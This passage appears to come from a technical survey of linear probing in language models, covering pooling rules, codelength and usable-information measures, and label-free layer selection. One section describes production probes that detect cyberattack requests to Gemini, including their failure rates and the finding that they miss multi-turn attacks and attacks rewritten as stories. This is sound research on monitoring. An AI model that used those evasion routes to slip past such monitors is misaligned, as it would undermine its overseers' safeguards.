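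Attention probes with a single head gave mixed results against mean probes on the first collection, but results improved on most datasets with two heads and again with eight. Mean probes did better with LBFGS, a standard optimiser for logistic regression, than with AdamW, which was used for the attention probes, so training both with AdamW would have made attention look better than it is.

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) found that, in a model with only 35 million parameters, mean pooling classified stories poorly and softmax weighting often concentrated on a single token. Using more heads may reduce this concentration, since EleutherAI found that attention generally spread over more tokens as the number of heads grew.

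### Very long inputs and the Gemini probes

The most detailed evidence on prompt length comes from a large model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google has not published. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of this model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but the long test prompts surrounded each request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. The researchers set each probe's threshold on short validation prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

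| Probe | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Rolling attention | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% |

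In these results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts at the chosen threshold and missed most of the attacks. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes attention pooling as triggering too often on long inputs. Dilution would explain the results, since hundreds of thousands of neutral tokens can together outweigh even one with a high attention weight.

The replacements all use a maximum somewhere. The moving-average probe gives each new token's score and the previous average equal weight, eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₁, and takes the highest value of e. MultiMax passes each activation through a small neural network, giving yₜ, and adds up the highest token score of each head:

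score = Σ over heads of maxₜ (v·yₜ)

where each head has its own v. Both designs catch nearly all the long attacks but raise many false alarms, as in the example with 1,000 tokens.

The rolling attention probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ (Σⱼ αⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

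The softmax denominator cancels within each window, so text outside a window can't dilute its score. Averaging also reduces the effect of isolated noisy tokens. With equal weights and the noise from the earlier example, the average of ten neighbouring tokens that each score 2 would be more than six standard deviations above zero, though none would stand out alone.

Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The rolling probe also had weaknesses unrelated to length. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

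These designs have little advantage when input length does not change. On 12 ordinary classification datasets with Gemma-2-9B, a ten-head attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the rolling version. The small-model experiments could not test inputs as long as the Gemini prompts, because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens and the two Gemma models accept at most 8,192. An experimenter can check for dilution in a small model by adding neutral text to the test examples and scoring them again.

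### Matching the rule to the property

For a property of one word, the last token of that word is the best starting point. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) probed for grammatical properties of words in mT5-base and ByT5-base, which both have fewer than a billion parameters. Probes on a word's last token were about 83% accurate in both models, compared with 75% and 76% for probes on the average of its tokens. In decoder-only models like GPT-2, unlike these two, the case for the last token is even stronger because earlier tokens carry no information about later ones.

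The last token also suits a short claim, especially when the data contain the same claim followed by "Yes" and by "No". The two versions have identical activations at every position except the last, so if a version has L tokens,

mean for "Yes" − mean for "No" = (h_L for "Yes" − h_L for "No") / L

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 items. Averaging adds no information about the difference and makes its size depend on the claim's length. Switching from averaging to the last token raised the AUROC of mass-mean probes by 0.022. It also moved a permutation control, which should score 0.5, from 0.474 to 0.498.

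The mean over tokens is a sensible default when a property, such as topic or tone, is spread over a whole document. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties of English passages, mostly 300 to 500 tokens long, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.770 for the mean, 0.764 for the last token, 0.748 for the maximum and 0.502 for the first token, which has no access to the rest of the passage. The best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, reached 0.780.

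The differences were larger than those averages on properties of medium difficulty, where the window-based rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. On several of the hardest properties, the probes had an AUROC near 0.4, which Agarwal attributes to the models' representations. But the negative examples were rewritten versions of the positive passages. If the cross-validation put a passage and its rewrite in different folds, the probes could have scored below chance for the same reason as in Kirin's experiment with pairs of replies.

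The mean is also the better rule for measuring how much of a document has a property. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, built ten-sentence paragraphs with a varying number of sentences about environmental, social or governance matters. In models of 8 to 31 billion parameters, the mean probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.93 with the number of these sentences. The best rule for classifying single sentences was the last token for environmental matters and the maximum for the other two, but probes that used these rules had correlations of 0.61 to 0.89.

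If the experimenter can fine-tune the model, the choice of tokens matters less, probably because training can move the relevant information to whichever tokens the classifier uses. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), F1 scores for the last token and the mean differed by less than 0.02 on both datasets with a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B.

For a generated answer, the mean over the answer's tokens is a good starting point if the probe is meant to capture the overall content. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by image captions, and pooled the activations of the 128 tokens it generated. They measured how closely the similarities between the resulting vectors matched the similarities between the images. Agreement was 0.411 for the mean, 0.351 for the maximum, 0.293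 for attention weights and 0.291 for the best single token. Averaging the prompt's tokens gave only 0.184, no better than single tokens near the end of the prompt. A cut-off at 128 tokens often falls in the middle of a sentence, so the last token is a particularly poor choice here. Wang, Isola and Cheung did not train probes, and all the models they tested had at least 7 billion parameters.

The maximum is worth trying when a single false detail should count against a long answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the maximum with the mean for detecting answers with made-up content, in models that include Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The maximum did better in all 12 model-dataset pairs, with average gains of 1.5 to 2.1 AUROC points on question answering. However, it was applied to features that a network had learned for the task, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that the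 maximum works poorly on raw activations. For a linear probe on a small model, the closest equivalent is to score each token and take the highest score, using a threshold set on answers of realistic length.

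## Comparing representations by the effort needed to read them

A layer sweep can end in a tie, as it did for ELMo, the recurrent model from the control-task experiments. With one random seed, a part-of-speech probe tagged 97.48% of words correctly at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another seed, it tagged 97.38% correctly at layer 1 and 97.48% at layer 2. The accuracies don't favor either layer, but a probe might still learn to tag parts of speech from far fewer examples at one of them. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, who report these figures in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that difference by treating probing as a problem of sending labels.

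### Online codelength

Suppose a sender has a set of activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability of p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for that label. This is 1 bit for p = 0.5, 0.15 bits for p = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1. The total over all labels is the probe's log loss, which logistic regression minimises together with a penalty on the weights.

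At the start, however, the receiver has no probe. In online coding, the two sides agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and a random seed, and then train identical probes as the labels arrive:

1. The sender transmits the first block of labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes.
2. Both sides train a probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, at −log₂ p bits per label.
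4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

If the first block has t₁ labels, the online codelength is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where the sum covers the labels after the first block, and pᵢ comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks. In practice nobody sends anything. The experimenter trains probes on growing portions of the data and adds up their losses on the portions that follow.

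For example, take 1,000 labels from two equally common classes, in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The losses are in bits per label:

| Labels | Loss, layer A | Cost, layer A | Loss, layer B | Cost, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.2 | 120 |
| Total | | 360 | | 450 |

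After training on 400 labels, the probes on both layers have the same loss. But layer A is easier to read because its probe has a lower loss with 100 and 200 labels.

A probe with a loss of 0.2 from the first label would have needed 200 bits to encode the labels. The remaining 160 bits for layer A and 250 for layer B come from the higher losses while the probes were still learning. Voita and Titov interpret this kind of surplus as the bits needed to describe the probe itself, although they measure it against the loss of a probe trained on all the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this reading by proving that the surplus is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. That length depends on which parameters the training algorithm tends to produce, not on how many there are, so the probes on layers A and B could have the same number of weights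 and still have different surpluses.

### Computing it for a small model

A codelength grows with the number of labels and classes, so researchers often report it relative to the uniform code, which uses log₂ K bits per label for K classes. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength, so higher is better. For layer A, this ratio is 1,000/360 = 2.8. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the inverse ratio, which is 0.36 for layer A, so lower is better.

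The uniform code is a weak baseline when one class is much more common than the others. If 90% of the labels are negative, a code based on class frequencies alone needs 0.47 bits per label, or 469 bits for 1,000 labels. A layer with a codelength of 450 bits would save only 19 bits over that code.

Overconfident probes can also spoil the comparison. A probe that gives its chosen label a probability of 0.99 but is wrong 20% of the time costs

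0.8 × 0.014 + 0.2 × 6.64 = 1.34 bits per label

which is worse than guessing between two equally common classes. This can easily happen in the first blocks, because 100 labels are too few to constrain 2,048 weights. The experimenter can avoid it by tuning the penalty with cross-validation on the labels already sent, as the receiver could do too. The procedure should be the same at every layer, because, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, the codelength depends on the learning algorithm.

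The order of the examples also matters, especially in small datasets, so it is best to average over several random orders. Examples from one source item should stay in the same block. For Llama 3.2 1B, the schedule above requires three probes per layer for each order, so ten orders across 17 layers, including layer 0, require 510 fits, not counting the search for a penalty. This is manageable with cached activations, though scores that need no probe are faster to compute.

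### Random labels and repeated runs

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a random tag, on about 950,000 words of English text. Their probe was a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The codelengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
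| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones because it could memorise a fixed tag for each word. But memorising took many examples, and the random tags needed 1.7 times as many bits to encode as the real ones. Accuracy was almost the same at layers 1 and 2, but the real tags needed 20% more bits at layer 2 than at layer 1.

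These results hardly changed with the size of the probe. In ten settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units, the codelength for the real tags was 163,000 to 173,000 bits at layer 0, 87,000 to 96,000 at layer 1 and 107,000 to 116,000 at layer 2. The layers ranked in the same order in all ten settings. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight settings and for the real tags in the other two. The codelengths also remained well separated across five random seeds. None of the ten probes was linear, however, so the ranking might differ with a linear probe.

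Voita and Titov also computed a variational codelength, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. The method also removes units that the probe does not need. At layer 1, the trained probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two kinds of code ranked the layers in the same order on this task.

On seven further tasks, the paper compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above layer 0 were random. Labelling semantic roles, such as who did what to whom, had a codelength of 381,000 bits at layer 0, 365,000 at layer 1 of the random copy and 212,000 at layer 1 of the trained model. Mixing in context with random weights therefore saved only 16,000 bits, compared with 169,000 with trained weights. Accuracy on this task was 81.1%, 84.4% and 91.9% respectively, so it also showed that training had helped.

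The paper says that layer 2 was worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks, but its figures include two exceptions. For named entities, the online code was slightly shorter at layer 2 (26,000 bits against 27,000), while the variational code was shorter at layer 1 (27,000 against 30,000). For classifying relations between words, the online code was also shorter at layer 2 and the variational code at layer 1. Codelength can distinguish layers that have the same accuracy, but small differences in codelength need error bars too.

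### The ranking can change with the number of labels

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that codelength depends on how much data the experimenter happens to have. They measured part-of-speech codelengths for ELMo with 461 labels and with 474,838. Their unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits:

| ELMo layer | Codelength, 461 labels | Codelength, 474,838 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
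|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | More than 474,838 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest with 474,838. This is probably because a probe can quickly learn the usual tags of common words from their input embeddings, but can't use those embeddings to tag words whose tags depend on context.

Whitney and colleagues give an artificial example of the same effect. One representation contains a copy of the label that is wrong, say, 10% of the time. A probe can use it after very few examples but never exceeds 90% accuracy. Another consists of d random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. A suitable learning algorithm needs roughly d examples to identify the subset and then makes no mistakes. The noisy copy therefore gives the shorter code when there are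 far fewer than d examples, but the random bits do when there are far more.

"Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors" proposes two measures that fix a target loss, ε, instead of a number of labels. The ε sample complexity is the number of labels a probe needs to reach a loss of ε. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above ε. With ε = 0.2 bits, layers A and B in the worked example have surpluses of 160 and 250 bits. If another 1,000 labels are collected and the loss stays at 0.2 bits, each codelength grows by 200 bits, to 560 and 650, but the surpluses do not change. If the probes never reach the target, both measures give only a lower bound, which shows that there is too little data to judge. This happened for all three ELMo layers with 461 labels.

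The target loss for a detector can be part of its specification, and ε sample complexity also works with a target accuracy. A researcher with no particular application can train a large model on the raw inputs and use its validation loss as the target, as Whitney and colleagues suggest, but the ranking of layers may then depend on this choice of target.

### Usable information

Codelength combines how well a probe finally does with how quickly it gets there. To isolate the final quality, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a fixed family of probes V, such as all linear probes. Let H(Y) be the lowest expected loss that any member of V can achieve on the label Y without seeing the activation h, and H(Y | h) the lowest it can achieve with it. The usable information is the difference:

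I(h → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

Every family must include probes that ignore the activation, so usable information can't be negative. A linear probe ignores the activation when its weights are zero. With two equally common classes, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the lowest loss a linear probe can reach is 0.2 bits on both layer A and layer B, each layer has 0.8 bits of usable information. The layers differ only in how many examples a probe needs to learn to use that information.

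If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If V is restricted, the two can differ greatly. For example, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But it has almost no usable information for a reader with realistic computing power, and decrypting it increases the usable information.

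The layers of a language model can similarly create usable information for linear probes. In Leung's experiment with negated adjectives, the words of each sentence fully determined the label, but a linear probe could read the label only after several blocks.

Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably from a finite sample if the family is not too complex. For linear models with bounded weights, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. Researchers estimate usable information from a trained probe's loss on held-out data. This usually underestimates it when training data are scarce, because the trained probe is not the best one in the family.

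### What a layer adds to a baseline

Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues developed to compare a layer with its input embedding, estimates a conditional form of usable information. With B for the baseline vector, it is

I(h → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h)

Plain subtraction estimates H(Y | B) − H(Y | h) instead. A probe that receives both vectors can ignore B, so the conditional value should be at least as high as the subtracted one.

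Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes, using layer 0 as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
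| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, half of layer 1's apparent lead disappears after conditioning. The layers add almost a full bit of information about grammatical relations, such as subject and object, which a word's identity often doesn't determine. For sentiment at layer 1, the conditional value is 0.01 lower than the subtracted one. This should be impossible in theory, so the difference must come from fitting error. Other differences of 0.01 in the table are therefore too small to interpret.

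In RoBERTa, conditioning on layer 0 changed the trend for part of speech and reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations. It did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

The baseline for a conditional probe has to include the relevant words. For a last-token probe, the layer-0 vector at that position may belong to a template token, in which case conditioning on it would remove nothing. The average of the layer-0 vectors over the whole text is a better baseline. The same problem arises in the spelling experiments of Acharya and colleagues. They found that probes can read a word's letters from its own tokens, largely because of the input embeddings, and that this changes little with model size. When a prompt asks about the letters, a second signal appears late in the network at the position where the answer begins, and only this signal grows with model size.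 A conditional probe would need the word's own vectors as its baseline to measure what the second signal adds.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper limit to the comparison. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, the ceiling is what the full input could predict, and a probe's score becomes

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, tiny transformers of up to 794,000 parameters learned to combine the results of several simulated studies. On data from a different distribution, the conditional gain for an internal quantity fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the new data contained less information, not because the model's representation had become worse. The largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the probe still recovered about 95% of it.

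The ceiling is usually unknown for published probes on language models, but the floor alone can be informative. Garg re-examined probes that predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Worldwide, short letter sequences in the names explained 61% of the variance in location, and the probes did clearly better. Within New York City, the letter sequences explained 33%, while the probes explained 22% in the smallest model and 36% in the largest. The New York results are not evidence of an internal map of the city, because borough names and street numbers predict location about as well as the probes do.

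### The dispute over probe strength

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue against restricting the probe at all. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between an activation and a property. Any probe's expected loss is at least as high as the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activation is known. A probe with a lower loss therefore gives a tighter estimate, so researchers should use the strongest one they can train. On this view, there is no difference between the representation containing the property and the probe having "just learned the task."

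Pimentel and colleagues note that, by this argument, the activations for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, provided that no two texts produce the same activations. The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, which can't add mutual information, and under that condition it doesn't remove any either. With perfect probes, probing the full activations at each layer would therefore give the same score every time, and the scores would provide information about language but not about the model.

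Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but conclude that mutual information is the wrong target. A code that assigned a unique whole number to every sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as a language model's activations, yet a linear probe could not read the property from it. They want to measure how much of the work of finding the property the model has already done, which is possible only with a restricted probe.

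Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, in 11 languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks and kept the best. BERT appeared to have more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages, and in Turkish it appeared to have 4.2% less. In theory, a vector that takes context into account can't have less information than the word alone. The negative result arose because the probes had limited data and the word's identity was harder to extract from BERT. Even the strongest available probes were therefore partly measuring ease of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues call on researchers to define more rigorously.

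Codelength and usable information are two such definitions. Both still require choosing a probe family, although the stability of codelength suggests that the choice matters less there. As a compromise, Belinkov describes trying increasingly complex probes and reporting how accuracy changes with complexity.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) points out that a transformer's own modules begin by taking weighted sums of the normalised residual stream, and that the next-token scores are a linear function of the final activation. Information that can't be read linearly from that activation can't affect the next token. This is a good argument for linear probes at the last layer but a weaker one for earlier layers, where a feedforward network can still turn a nonlinear pattern into a linear one.

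The same paper also tested whether a stronger probe would change its conclusion. Its probes predicted what type of opponent a language model was facing in a repeated game. As the prediction required more steps of inference, a neural network with two hidden layers lost accuracy in the same way as a linear probe, so in this case the information had not just moved into a form that a network of that size could read.

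### Which score for which purpose

When labels are scarce, the useful comparison is between learning curves. Someone with 300 labels and one detector to train should compare held-out losses after training on about 300 labels, since the final detector will never be trained on fewer. Codelength can break a tie, but it also counts losses from smaller training sets. In Whitney and colleagues' experiment with 461 labels, layer 0 had a clearly shorter code than layer 1, but their final losses were almost equal (0.75 and 0.74 nats). Codelength or ε sample complexity is more useful when the same layer will later be probed for many new properties, each with only a few labels.

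If a linear monitor is trained once and then left unchanged, the effort needed to train it doesn't matter, so layers A and B would be equally good. The right score is the held-out performance of the same kind of linear probe that will run, which estimates the usable information for that probe family. A neural network probe's success at some layer is irrelevant here. The experimenter should also check the monitor's errors at the intended threshold.

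To support a scientific claim that a model computes a property rather than copying it from the words, a researcher should use conditional probing, and should choose the probe family and the baseline before seeing the scores. Codelength can support the claim by showing that the real labels take far fewer bits to send than random ones. The researcher can combine the two methods by also giving the codelength probe the baseline vector.

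Codelength may also hint at whether the model uses a property. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that a model's predictions were more often consistent with properties with shorter codes, though this is only a correlation.

The strongest-probe rule is best justified when a researcher claims that a property is absent. To argue that a layer has lost some information, the researcher should try powerful probes with plenty of data. Even if those probes fail, the result shows only that the information is hard to extract.

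## Ranking layers without training a probe on each

A layer sweep needs labelled examples and a fitted probe for every candidate. An experimenter may have no labels yet, too few to compare layers reliably, or too many candidates to try. Probing all eight sites in every block of the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B would take 640 probes for each property. Measuring codelength would take even more, because it requires several probes per layer. Several groups have instead tried to rank layers by a number computed from the activations, such as how many directions the activations spread over.

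### Entropy and effective rank

Put the activations in a matrix Z with one row per item and one column per coordinate. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … give the size of the data along a set of perpendicular directions. Matrix entropy turns their squares into shares that add up to 1, and takes the entropy of the shares:

qᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

S = −Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ

S is low when a few directions dominate and highest when all are equally strong.

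Skean and colleagues use this formula to compute both prompt entropy and dataset entropy. The rows are the token vectors of one prompt for prompt entropy, and the average token vector of each prompt for dataset entropy. If the tokens within each prompt have nearly identical vectors but the prompts lie far apart, prompt entropy is low and dataset entropy is high.

Effective rank uses the singular values without squaring them:

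pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) popularised effective rank as a way to judge image models without labels. If four singular values have shares of 0.25 each, the entropy is ln 4 and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940, and the effective rank is e^0.940, or about 2.6. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

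Squaring gives the largest value even more weight. In the second case the squared shares are 0.942, 0.019, 0.019 and 0.019, so exp(S) is only 1.3. Effective rank is never less than exp(S). Skean and colleagues state a theorem that it never exceeds exp(S), but this example contradicts it.

### Intrinsic dimension

A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to give a position on it. Its intrinsic dimension is therefore 2. The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) estimates this number from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each activation and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly at that scale, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows

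P(μ > x) = x^(−d), for x ≥ 1

where d is the intrinsic dimension. The average of ln μ is then 1/d, so an average of 0.05 gives an estimate of 20. The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.04 in 20, so small changes in the distances can change a high estimate a lot.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models are far smaller than the number of coordinates in their activations. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates, including GPT-2. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports a range of 5 to 38 in models with up to 4,096 coordinates.

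### The lowest-entropy rule

In slides for a 2025 conference, Skean and colleagues recommend using the layer with the lowest prompt entropy when there are no labels. They limit the rule to transformers trained to predict the next token, and claim a gain of 5 to 10% without any training. In their earlier results for Pythia-410M, the best layer's average score was 7% higher than the last layer's in relative terms. If the claimed gain is also relative, the rule would have to pick a layer close to the best to achieve it on that model.

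The evidence in their paper is less direct. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, prompt entropy correlated strongly with task scores, but some other measures correlated more strongly, including curvature (the average angle by which the path from token to token turns). Entropy and task scores both change gradually with depth, so they can correlate well even if the layer with the lowest entropy is several layers from the one with the highest score. A fixed middle layer would also beat the last layer on these tasks.

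Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the dip in entropy to a single token. In the middle layers, the start token's vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than before. If its length is 1,000 and 100 other tokens have vectors of length 10, its squared length is 1,000,000 and theirs add up to 10,000. One direction then has at least 99% of the total, so the entropy is close to zero whatever the other tokens contain.

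An experiment on Llama 3 8B supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the first feedforward network's output for the start token, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M, the start token's vector grows at layer 5 for every input, so the dip always begins at the same layer.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues defend the rule by replying that performance on text-embedding tasks does peak in the layers where entropy is low. These layers span roughly 20 to 85% of the depth, or layers 4 to 13 in Llama 3.2 1B. The rule may therefore find a good region, but it gives little reason to prefer one of these ten layers to another. It is also worth computing the entropy without the start token, since many probes never use that token.

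Not every model has such a dip. Skean and colleagues found high entropy throughout BERT and a fairly flat curve in Mamba. Li and Subramani counted how many principal components are needed to explain a fixed share of the variance in word activations. This number dropped sharply in the middle layers of some models but fell smoothly with depth in Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2. If prompt entropy also fell smoothly with depth, the rule would select the last layer.

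*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule, selecting a high-entropy layer from the second half of the network. Entropy peaked at layer 28 in Qwen3-4B and layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B. The selected layer is used for speculative decoding, in which a faster draft model proposes tokens for a larger model to check. Both rules could be right for their different purposes, but neither low nor high entropy is a general sign of a useful layer.

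### The first peak of intrinsic dimension

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested these measures most directly in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. They trained small neural networks on activations from five models to detect wrong answers to questions, compared several criteria for choosing the layer, and proposed their own, the first effective peak of intrinsic dimension (FEPoID).

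The estimated dimension often peaks in the middle layers and again, usually higher, near the output. The first peak may reflect abstract meaning and the second details of wording. FEPoID goes through the peaks in order of depth and selects the first that passes a check on the next w layers. A peak fails if the estimate rises steadily from the first of those layers to the last and ends above the peak.

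For example, suppose the estimates at layers 1 to 8 are 10, 14, 13, 15, 17, 16, 12 and 18. With w = 3, FEPoID rejects the peak at layer 2, because the next three values rise from 13 to 17, and selects layer 5. Choosing the highest dimension would give layer 8. With w = 7, FEPoID would select layer 2, because the values it checks after that layer don't rise steadily. Wang and colleagues used w = 7 for most models but w = 3 for Llama 3.2 1B. They found that the choice of w made little difference in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, except on one dataset.

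The table gives the average AUROC over five question-answering datasets. The probes used the last token of either the answer or its first sentence.

| Criterion | Needs labels | 1B, last token | 1B, first sentence | 3B, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effective rank | No | 0.610 | 0.656 | 0.709 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | No | 0.648 | 0.740 | 0.791 |
| Lowest curvature | No | 0.702 | 0.769 | 0.811 |
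| FEPoID | No | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.834 |
| Lowest validation loss | Yes | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.832 |

Two further criteria, based on the gradients of the probe's loss, also needed labels and did worse than validation loss in every column.

FEPoID did about as well as choosing a layer by validation loss, which amounts to a layer sweep, and did better on two summarisation datasets. With Mistral-7B, its average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.712 for validation loss. This is the best evidence for a criterion that doesn't use labels. But the comparison did not include choosing by validation AUROC, which is more natural because loss also penalises overconfidence, and overconfidence doesn't affect AUROC.

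Wang and colleagues describe FEPoID's layers as optimal or close to it, but on some datasets another criterion led to a clearly better layer. With Llama 3.2 1B and the last token, choosing the layer by validation loss gave an AUROC 0.015 higher than FEPoID's on one dataset and 0.018 higher on another. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the largest such difference was 0.035.

In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues used logistic regression to compare the selected layer with the three layers on each side. The selected layer was the best of the seven on three of the five datasets and within about 0.002 AUROC of the best on the other two. On one dataset, AUROC fell from 0.885 at the selected layer to 0.792 at the next layer, then rose to 0.856 at the layer after that. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so a fitting problem probably caused some of these differences.

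### LOES, a fast score that uses labels

*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) proposes Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), which selects several layers, usually three or four, and joins their vectors. It uses labels from 20% of the training data.

For each layer, LOES fits a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict the labels. This has an exact solution, so it needs no repeated training steps:

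W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where X contains the activations, Y has one column of zeros and ones for each class, and λ sets the penalty. LOES then combines the regression's error with measures of geometry. It prefers layers whose variance is spread evenly and whose class means are far apart, and it penalises similarity to layers it has already selected.

Batra and colleagues compared ways of choosing four layers of ModernBERT, a 22-layer text model trained to fill in masked words. The two tasks here sort requests to a digital assistant, and "trained probes" means selecting the four layers whose own probes were most accurate:

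| Selection | Accuracy, first task | Accuracy, second task |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 78.1% | 62.8% |
| Curvature | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| Intrinsic dimension | 90.4% | 73.7% |
| Entropy | 91.9% | 74.6% |
| Random | 93.9% | 77.5% |
| LOES | 94.5% | 78.5% |
| Trained probes, five epochs | 94.6% | 78.8% |

On both tasks, random layers beat all three measures that ignore labels. The main benefit here seems to come from using several layers at different depths, although a random draw can be lucky and the lowest-entropy rule wasn't designed for models that fill in masked words. Batra and colleagues also tried all 220 sets of three layers in BERT-base, and LOES came within 1.2 points of the best set on one task and 1.7 points on another.

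LOES took 5 seconds to select its layers, compared with 840 seconds for the trained probes. Most of the speedup probably comes from solving for the weights exactly, which an ordinary sweep can also do.

### The same ranking for every property

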